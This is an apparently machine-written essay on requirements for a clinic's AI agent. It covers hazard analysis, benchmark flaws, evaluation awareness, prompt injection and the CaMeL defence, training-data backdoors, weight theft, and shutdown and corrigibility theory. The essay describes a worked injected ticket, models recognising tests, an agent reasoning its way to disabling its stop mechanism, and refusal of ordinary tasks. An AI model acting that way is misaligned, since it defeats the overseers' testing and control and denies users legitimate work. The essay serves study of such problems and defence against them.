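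The analysts begin by listing losses and hazards. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives Leveson's definition of a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For a chemical reactor, Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists deaths from toxic exposure as a loss and the release of the chemical as a hazard. The distinction is useful because designers can prevent a release but can't control who is nearby. At the clinic, the loss is that a patient's cancer goes undiagnosed for too long. The hazard is that a patient with an urgent referral has no appointment and no one on staff knows.

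Next they draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The manager sends tickets to the agent, the agent changes the software, and the software changes the calendar. Receptionists see the calendar, but it shows only current bookings, so the drawing reveals that no one is notified when a booking disappears.

In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask how it could cause the hazard. Thomas (2020) lists four ways and turns each into a form of requirement. For an alert to the receptionist about a lost booking, they might give:

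| How the command can be unsafe | At the clinic | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The software deletes an urgent booking and sends no alert | The software shall send an alert whenever it deletes an urgent booking |
| Harmful when given | Alerts about cancellations that patients asked for bury the important ones | The software shall not send alerts for those cancellations |
| Given at the wrong time | The alert arrives after the weekend | The software shall send the alert within ten minutes of the deletion |
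| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The alert vanishes when the receptionist opens another window | The software shall display the alert until the patient has a new slot |

Finally, the analysts work out why the unsafe command might occur. A common cause is that the controller has incorrect information about the situation, as when the lander's computer registered a landing in mid-air. At the clinic, the agent may have encountered only collisions in which one patient clicked twice, so deleting the later booking was harmless. The analysts would then add a requirement that the software check whether both bookings belong to the same patient.

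The double-booking rule was too narrow, and the analysis produced several more requirements. It is harder to say how many hazards such an analysis misses. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. But STPA is their own method, and comparing methods does not show how many hazards all of them missed.

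### Searching for hazards nobody has listed

Some hazards become apparent only in use. Dobbe discusses a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the system could not recognise a lorry crossing its path, and that Tesla had not designed it to.

The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when a vehicle has no fault but its intended function isn't good enough. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer improves the design or restricts its use to address known hazardous scenarios, and must also search for unknown ones, for example by driving and simulating a wide range of conditions. The developer must then argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

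The clinic can similarly review a random sample of the agent's work for harms missing from its hazard list. If reviewers find none in 1,000 tickets, then by the rule of three the rate of unlisted hazards is at most about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This limit covers only hazards that reviewers would recognise, and they could miss a deleted booking because it leaves little trace.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

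A requirement can name the right property and still use the wrong measure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If 2 in every 1,000 users have melanoma, an app that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate. Accuracy also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight. Whether they should have equal weight is a value judgement, so doctors and patients should have a say in choosing the measure.

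Psychologists use the term construct validity for how far a test score supports a claim about what the test is supposed to measure. It matters for AI because developers often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences. Then 29 experts reviewed the 445 articles that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark.

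Of the benchmark articles reviewed, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that researchers widely accept. "Harmlessness" is a typical contested term. Of all the articles, 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough because two experts reviewing the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

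In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings, leaving out eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable or uninformative. Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning mostly did. Pairs of benchmarks for bias, or for refusing harmful requests, often gave almost unrelated rankings, and some pairs were negatively correlated.

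Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, may partly reflect reasoning ability. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, but a requirement for "low bias" that relied on it could be met by improving the model's reasoning.

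The scoring method also mattered, since benchmarks that used a language model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks of the same property did. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations may only mean that a word such as "bias" covers several unrelated things. Either way, an inspector needs to know which behaviour the requirement covers and cannot tell that from a benchmark's name alone.

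### Tests that reject correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, shows how hard it is to get even a concrete test right. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model is given the report and the code and writes a fix, which must pass a set of hidden tests. To build the set, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidate problems in 2024, with three engineers per problem.

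OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem did not describe. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

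The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found difficult, which are more likely than average to be faulty. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

Scores could also be too high. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so the models had probably seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem statement didn't mention. Scores on this benchmark therefore reflected memory and luck in guessing names as well as ability.

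OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the company later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too. An evidence clause that relies on a benchmark should therefore require someone to inspect the failures, and some of the passes, by hand. The same applies to the clinic's own software tests, particularly because the agent can edit them.

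### When the system recognises the test

Even a well-made test can mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. In 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model frequently wrote that it was probably being tested, so Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment.

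A simple model shows how much this could weaken a statistical claim. Suppose the clinic agent recognises a share d of test tickets and never fails on those, while on all other tickets it fails at its normal rate p. The failure rate in the test is then p(1 − d), and n clean trials support only the bound

p ≤ 3 / (n(1 − d)).

If the agent recognises none of 3,000 clean tickets as tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The bound rises to 1 in 500 if the agent recognises half of them, and to 1 in 100 if it recognises 90%. If it recognises them all, the test gives no bound. Testers could make up for a known recognition rate below 100% by running more trials, but they don't know the rate. Counting how often a model writes that it is in a test gives only a minimum for that rate, since the model may recognise a test without writing so.

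Testers can remove obvious signs of a test, such as a patient called "Test Patient" or a database with no history. They can also compare test results with a careful audit of live work. If the agent fails on 1 in 1,000 test tickets and 1 in 200 live ones, it may be recognising 80% of the tests, or the live tickets may be harder. Either way, the clinic would have reason to distrust the test. Proofs about the access layer still hold, because the layer blocks a forbidden request whether or not the agent recognises a test.

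### A draft requirement for the clinic agent's specification

The people who review a specification determine which harms they are likely to notice. Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. AI systems that classified people by risk played a central part. Dobbe argues that the designers should have modelled what a wrong classification would do to a family's finances and health. A family that had been through it could have told them. The draft requirement for the clinic therefore puts patients on the review panel:

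The agent's written requirements shall rule out outcomes that the clinic's staff and patients would reject, for the kinds of tickets the clinic received in the past year. A panel of a doctor, a receptionist, two patients and a software engineer, none employed by the developer, shall carry out a four-step hazard analysis and match every hazard to a requirement that excludes it. The panel shall then examine 300 randomly drawn tickets on which the agent met every written requirement. Each member shall mark unacceptable outcomes before discussing them with the others. The rate of outcomes that any member marks shall be at most 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, which means that no member may mark any of the 300. The clinic shall keep the hazard list and all the marks as evidence. An outside tester shall also hide 20 additional tickets with harmful outcomes among the 300, and the panel shall find all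 20. The panel shall repeat the review whenever the requirements or the agent's model change.

At five minutes a ticket, each member spends 25 hours on the 300 tickets. The resulting bound is still loose, since at 40 tickets a day it allows an unacceptable outcome every two and a half days. The hazard analysis has to cover rarer, more serious outcomes.

The weakest part is the panel. The draft doesn't define "unacceptable" and relies on the judgement of five people, so a different five could reach a different verdict. Two patients who can spare 25 hours are unlikely to include someone who works shifts or struggles to read English, and such patients may be the ones whose bookings go missing. The planted outcomes don't solve this, because the tester can plant only harms that somebody has thought of.

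## Security: resisting deliberate manipulation

The panel reviewed tickets from staff and patients with ordinary requests for the clinic. An attacker can write a ticket designed to make the agent fail, and a random sample of last year's tickets may contain none like it.

Security is resistance to intentional manipulation by people who have no authority to change what the system does. A patient breaches it by writing a ticket that makes the agent reveal a neighbour's appointments. Robustness concerns inputs that were not designed to cause a failure, such as misspelt tickets or natural changes in what patients ask for. Misuse is harm done with legitimate access, as when a receptionist uses the agent to look up a neighbour's appointments out of curiosity.

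Rare failures matter more under attack, because the attacker chooses the input. Suppose the agent mishandles one ticket in a million, always because of the same odd combination of words. At 40 tickets a day, the clinic would receive that combination by chance about once in 68 years, but an attacker who finds it can send it every morning.

### Naming the attacker

Whether the clinic agent is secure depends on who attacks it. It might withstand a teenager with a patient account but fail against a former employee of the developer. A claim that it is secure can therefore be checked only against a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they know and can do, and what they want.

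*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) studies agents that browse the web. Its threat model assumes an attacker who can change the pages they control, but not the user's task, the agent's weights or the defence. The attacker can also try an attack on the defended agent, see the response and revise the attack, for up to 10 rounds.

With a threat model, a requirement can take a checkable form:

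for every attacker with access A and budget B, P(the attacker achieves goal G) ≤ p.

Certified robustness is a special case where the attacker can make only small changes to an input and a proof shows that p is 0. An inspector needs the same details to check compliance with a legal duty of cybersecurity, such as the one in the EU AI Act.

The attacker's budget matters because a larger budget allows more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

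Real attempts are not independent. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, when the US AI Safety Institute repeated its attacks on an agent, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, two would have been enough to reach 82%, so some of the attacker's goals were probably much harder to achieve than others, even with repeated attempts. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests examining the results for each of the attacker's tasks as well as the average. A requirement should therefore name the attacker's goals and apply p to a whole campaign of attempts.

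### Instructions hidden in data

The clinic agent's input is the part most exposed to attack, because any patient can send it text. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in data that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. It works because the model receives the clinic's instructions and the patient's ticket as a single stream of text. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody has a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its text while safely applying them to another part.

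Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in data, or filter the data before the model reads it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out that both approaches generally rely on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee. Developers can instead build the system so that injected instructions can do little harm even if the model follows them.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It uses two language models. A privileged model plans the work and never receives untrusted data. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes that data. An interpreter, which is a conventional program, sits between them and carries out the plan.

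### A malicious ticket, step by step

Suppose a patient logs in, chooses "move an appointment" from a menu and asks for Thursday. The ticket also contains an instruction to email the day's patient list to an outside address.

The privileged model receives the clinic's standing instruction for moving appointments and a description of the available tools. It does not receive the ticket. It writes a short program:

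```
ticket  = read_ticket()
day     = ask_quarantined_model("Which day does the patient want?", ticket, Date)
patient = logged_in_patient()
move_appointment(patient, day)
send_email(patient.email, "Your appointment has moved.")
```

The interpreter runs the first line, stores the ticket's text and tags it as untrusted. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the text, including the hidden instruction. Even if the model follows that instruction, it can return only a date. The interpreter tags the date as untrusted too, because it came from the ticket.

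Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against the clinic's policies. The policies allow moving an appointment to an untrusted date, but the patient's identity must come from the login. An email may go only to an address from the clinic's records. Both actions pass the check, and the appointment moves to Thursday. No line of the program reads the patient list, so the list is not sent out.

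The tags protect against a carelessly written plan. If the program had taken the email address from the ticket, the attacker could have supplied their own address and, without tags, received the confirmation. With tags, the interpreter would block the email or ask a receptionist to approve it. Willison's 2023 proposal for the two-model arrangement had no tags, and he credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding this flaw.

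Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee control-flow integrity. If the instruction and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and the interpreter works correctly, untrusted data cannot add an action to the plan. The guarantee holds for every possible ticket and doesn't depend on either model's ability to recognise an attack.

The attacker can still influence choices that the plan leaves open. If the program gives urgent cases an emergency slot, an attacker can write a ticket that leads the quarantined model to classify a sore thumb as urgent. A patient could also get a slot by lying to a receptionist, so the clinic may already have a way to deal with false claims.

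Writing a plan as a program also lets a verifier examine it before anything happens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates CaMeL's plans into a finite model and checks rules about the order of actions. CaMeL's own policies apply to one action at a time, so they cannot naturally express a rule that every open ticket must eventually be closed. The added check may reject some safe plans because it assumes that loops may run any number of times.

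### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers a single agent. If the clinic's agent passes its result to a second agent, text that the sender handled as data can arrive as part of the recipient's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on 949 attacks for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL on each agent separately. All the attacks that still succeeded with CaMeL crossed from one agent to another in this way. None succeeded once the interpreter also kept data and instructions apart in messages between agents.

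CaMeL also needs someone to write and update the policies. A policy that is too loose lets an attack through, while one that is too strict sends many approval requests to the receptionist, who may start approving everything.

A more basic limitation is that the plan has to exist before the privileged model has access to the ticket's contents. This works for requests chosen from a menu. But a fault report such as "the calendar shows the wrong month" determines what the agent should do, so a member of staff would have to read it and restate it as an instruction, which is work the clinic bought the agent partly to avoid.

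### What CaMeL costs

Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL can still complete vary widely. Most come from AgentDojo, a test with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces, banks and travel services. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) cite a published result of 53.6% of tasks completed by CaMeL with OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 83.0% for an undefended agent, but they could not fully reproduce CaMeL's result. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a separate run in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. These results are hard to reconcile with the "comparable task performance" that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) attributes to CaMeL.

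CaMeL's policy checks cause some of its failures to complete tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 task runs with the checks on, and apparently about twice as many with them off.

The loss is smaller with better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance work, where it lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. However, the team ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures leave out the burden that policies would place on the clinic.

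CaMeL also needs more computation. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, where tokens are the word fragments that language models process. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a computer, attributes most of the computation to the planning model. This model can't look at the screen to decide what to do, so it has to write long plans that cover every situation the agent might meet.

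### Filters and training

On AgentDojo, a good filter looks better than CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared several defences for an agent running on GPT-4o:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 27.8% |
| Detector for suspicious text | 41.5% | 8.0% |
| Language model that removes suspicious text | 74.1% | 0.0% |
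| CaMeL (published figures) | 53.6% | 0.0% |

The two zeros mean different things. CaMeL's zero is supported by an argument that also covers future tickets. The filter's zero is a count of failures on one set of attacks, and the filter is itself a language model reading text that an attacker wrote. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who built the filter, say the attacks in such tests are weak and call for stronger ones.

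Training has the same weakness, and its results may not carry over to other kinds of tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but 53.4% on a test with less predictable tasks.

Results can also change when new attacks are tried. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of a selection of existing attacks succeeded against a recent model, even without a defence. But 17.5% of a newly built set succeeded against the undefended model, and the same share succeeded against SecAlign. Only 7.5% succeeded against each of two filters, and 2.5% against CaMeL. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit a set of 40 attacks. If so, CaMeL stopped two more attacks than each filter. Task success was 90% with one of the filters and 27.5% with CaMeL.

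The clinic's choice depends on what an attack could do. A filter may be good enough for an agent that can only move appointments, since staff can move them back. The clinic can't take back a leaked patient list, so the stronger guarantee is probably worth the lost tasks for an agent that could leak one.

### Testers who adapt, and results that expire

Defences that pass a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who study the defence and adapt. An evidence clause therefore has to name a tester who is free to do the same. CAISI also says evaluations need to be adaptive, because red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, can reveal new weaknesses in systems that withstand known attacks.

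Public competitions are one way to find such testers. CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers analysed one in which participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of their attacks without any defence, but they caution that large-scale adaptive testing broke every leading model it covered.

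The security result also needs an expiry date, because attackers learn, and it can go out of date even if the software and the tickets stay the same. By contrast, a double-booking rate measured in March is still a fair guide in September if neither has changed much.

A security requirement should also set a minimum for useful work, since an agent that refuses every task is perfectly secure. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo, perhaps because the tasks resembled a security test. Dantas and colleagues recommend measuring the safe success rate, which counts only tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely.

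### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act before the agent exists, by planting documents in the model's training data. This is called data poisoning, and its usual purpose is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the model otherwise behaves normally.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a larger training set dilutes the poison, as developers might hope. They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned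 documents into the text and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, which was harmless and easy to measure. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

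The study planted a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that 250 documents could plant something subtle in a much larger model. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

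A percentage is therefore the wrong measure for a requirement about training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a rule allowing up to 0.1% of the text to come from unchecked sources would admit about 155,000 documents of the size used in the experiment, more than 600 times as many as the attack needed. A better evidence clause would require a record of where each document came from and who could have changed it. Keeping such a record is impractical for text from the whole web, but possible for the much smaller set of tickets a developer might use to fine-tune the clinic agent.

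### Stolen weights

Stealing the model's weights weakens every other security claim about the clinic's agent, even though the theft does not manipulate the agent. The thief can run the copy without the clinic's guards and practice attacks on it as often as they like, so a limit on the number of tickets they may send no longer restrains them much.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and defined five security levels, each for a more capable attacker than the last. *Security*, a presentation published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protecting against amateurs, level 3 against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target.

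A requirement for "level 3" is much better than one for "secure storage" because it specifies an attacker. The higher levels are harder to check. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes level 5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. No inspector can hire such an institution to test the defenses, so the evidence has to be a safety case, meaning a list of protective measures and an argument that they are enough.

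Someone also has to choose the security level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the approach from weights to research secrets, describes what defending against each kind of attacker would probably require but does not prescribe a level. States are unlikely to want a clinic's appointment software, but they may well want the general-purpose model it runs on. The model's developer therefore has to set the level, and the clinic can only ask to see an independent audit.

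### A draft requirement for the clinic agent

The draft combines a check of the design with an adaptive test:

> A person who holds one patient account must not be able to make the agent reveal or change another patient's records, or send clinic data to an address outside the clinic's records. This applies to an attacker who knows the agent's design and policies and submits up to 200 tickets over three days, but has no staff account and no copy of the weights. The evidence must show with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 10 such attackers would succeed. An independent inspector must read the code and confirm that no text from a ticket reaches the model that plans the agent's actions unless a member of staff has read and restated it. In addition, 29 independent testers who have experience attacking similar agents must work separately within the same limits, revising their tickets in response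 to the agent's replies, and none may succeed. With the same defences on, the agent must correctly complete at least 210 of 300 ordinary tickets. The developer must produce records showing that staff reviewed every ticket used to train the model. The result expires after six months, or as soon as anyone changes the model, its tools or its policies.

The threshold of 1 in 10 is loose because each trial is now a three-day campaign by one person rather than a single ticket. The 29 campaigns take 87 working days, and lowering the threshold to 1 in 100 would take 299 testers and 897 working days. At a success rate of 1 in 10, five competent attackers in a year would have a 41% chance of at least one breach. The clinic therefore has to rely mainly on the design, and the testers' main job is to find mistakes in the policies and the interpreter.

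The weakest part is the assumption that the testers resemble the attackers. The 95% figure applies only if the 29 testers are like a random sample of the people who might attack the clinic, and nobody can draw such a sample. A real attacker may be more skilled or know the receptionist. The six-month expiry is also a guess about how quickly attackers improve, and a technique that appears the day after the test could invalidate the result.

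## Control: keeping people able to correct and stop the system

If an attacker gets through, or an assumption behind a proof turns out to be false, the clinic has to stop its agent and undo its actions. Russell and colleagues call this control. A person may be in the loop, approving each action before it happens, or on the loop, watching the system and stepping in when something looks wrong.

To keep control of an agent, people need a stop button that works, an agent that doesn't resist it, and someone who notices in time that it needs pressing. A badly designed button might close the agent's session but leave its database update running. An agent might move its work to a program that the button doesn't reach. A receptionist who reviews the agent's changes might approve a harmful one because the last 200 were fine.

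### What counts as stopped

"Shut down" is hard to define. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that receives a shutdown signal while it is constructing a building. Letting go of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it has to dismantle the building first, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

Suppose a clinic's AI agent is moving 300 appointments to a new calendar and someone stops it after 150. Some patients may now be in both calendars, or in neither. A requirement therefore has to specify what happens after a stop, for example that the agent writes nothing more and the database cancels any unfinished change. It also has to cover programs the agent started or scheduled, because a nightly job it wrote last week would otherwise keep changing bookings.

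The access layer between the agent and the clinic's records is a good place for the stop mechanism. Once a staff member sets a stop flag, the layer blocks every write from the agent and its programs. The developer can prove this rule the same way as the layer's other rules, provided the agent can't change or bypass the layer.

### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any instinct for self-preservation. Suppose the clinic agent aims only to close tickets, has 40 to close today, and expects a 10% chance that staff will stop it halfway. On average it will close 38, and disabling the stop mechanism would raise that to 40.

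Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that arguments of this kind cover only one of the agent's goals. An agent may also care about people's wishes, and that concern could easily outweigh two tickets. The objection is fair, but the developer still has to show that the agent has such a goal and that the goal is strong enough.

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. They list four criteria. A corrigible agent

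- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not manipulate or deceive them
- repairs safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault
- preserves their ability to correct and stop it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Soares and colleagues would rather completely remove an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown than penalise it for blocking its off switch. They think a penalty is a mistake because the agent would still gain from staying on, so it would have a reason to look for ways to stay on that the penalty doesn't cover.

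### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed removing it by compensation. Soares and colleagues developed the idea for a shutdown button. Let U_N score the agent's normal work and U_S score how well it shuts down. The agent maximises

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,
U = U_S + f if somebody does,

where, for each action a the agent might take beforehand,

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

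If the remaining work is worth 20 and shutting down is worth 5, then f is 15, so the agent expects 20 either way. It gains nothing by protecting the button or pressing it. Once somebody presses the button, f is fixed, so the agent does best by shutting down properly.

Because f fully compensates the agent for any loss after a press, the agent plans its work without considering what would happen after one. If it can write the clinic's nightly job in two ways, and the version that ignores stop commands runs a second faster, it picks that version. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent would not accept even the smallest loss to keep the things it builds stoppable, so it fails the last of their four criteria.

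The agent also has an incentive to "manage the news". In one example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent values the plan at 10 and builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might instead do something alarming after bad news, so that people press it.

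### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for an agent with an incentive to keep its off switch. Their agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the clinic agent finds what look like duplicate patient records and considers merging them. It estimates a 0.7 probability that the merge is worth +40, and a 0.3 probability that the records belong to different people, which would make the merge worth −60. A person who always judges correctly would allow the merge in the first case and stop it in the second.

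| Agent's choice | If the merge is good (0.7) | If the merge is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +40 | −60 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a perfect judge decide | +40 | 0 | 28 |

Deferring is worth 18 more than acting because the person's decision carries information that the agent lacks. If the person presses the off switch, the merge would have been bad, and not merging is the better outcome by the agent's own standard.

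People make mistakes, so suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of merge it is. Deferring is then worth

(1 − e) × 0.7 × 40 − e × 0.3 × 60 = 28 − 46e,

which is more than 10 as long as e is below 18/46, or about 0.39. The agent should therefore defer even to a rather unreliable person. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors.)

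### When the agent is sure of itself

The incentive to defer shrinks as the agent becomes more confident, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves show. With the same stakes:

| Agent's confidence that the merge is good | Gain from deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which the agent should ignore the person |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 18 | 39% |
| 90% | 6 | 14% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

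An agent that is certain defers only to somebody who never errs. People sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But people need an off switch mostly for cases where the agent is confident and wrong.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a game around that case. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider theory behind the off-switch game. The agent's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. In half of those cases, the agent calculates that an action is worth 54 when it is really worth −50, and no instruction changes that estimate. These cases are only 5% of the total, but they make the game's expected value negative whatever the person does. If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown command, the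 person can get an expected value of 0.9. This benefit disappears if the agent can take a route on which the command is unavailable.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. This defends the theorem but doesn't help the clinic. A more practical reply is Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' recommendation to give the agent the right amount of uncertainty. They warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also note that an agent with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

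I think Carey's argument is stronger if the requirement has to be checkable. He wants shutdown to depend on one small verified module rather than on the agent's whole system of beliefs and values. That would be easier to check because an inspector can read a small module, whereas nobody can currently read a language model's probability distribution over what the clinic wants.

### Interruptions during training

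Stopping an agent while it learns can also teach it the wrong thing. Suppose staff often interrupt the clinic agent during long database updates because they slow down the calendar. If training scores those unfinished runs as failures, the agent may learn to avoid updates that the clinic needs.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. Off-policy learning algorithms estimate how well the best continuation would have gone, rather than how the interrupted run actually went. If there are limits on how often interruptions occur, such an algorithm learns the same best policy as it would have without them.

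The result concerns what an agent learns from interruptions, and doesn't guarantee that an agent able to plan ahead will leave the switch alone. Developers also commonly train language-model agents on the outcomes of the agents' own runs, which is not the off-policy setting. So they should at least record which runs people interrupted and how training scored those runs.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

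In 2024, Elliott Thornley described the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to prevent the button press, while an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it.

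Thorstad disputes the assumption that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about whether it has tampered. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working and also prefer to stop when asked. The theorem doesn't rule out such an agent, but it shows what training would have to achieve.

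Thornley's proposed solution is an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid, where stepping on a button delays shutdown. The agents learned to collect coins almost as well as possible for each length of run, while choosing between lengths roughly at random.

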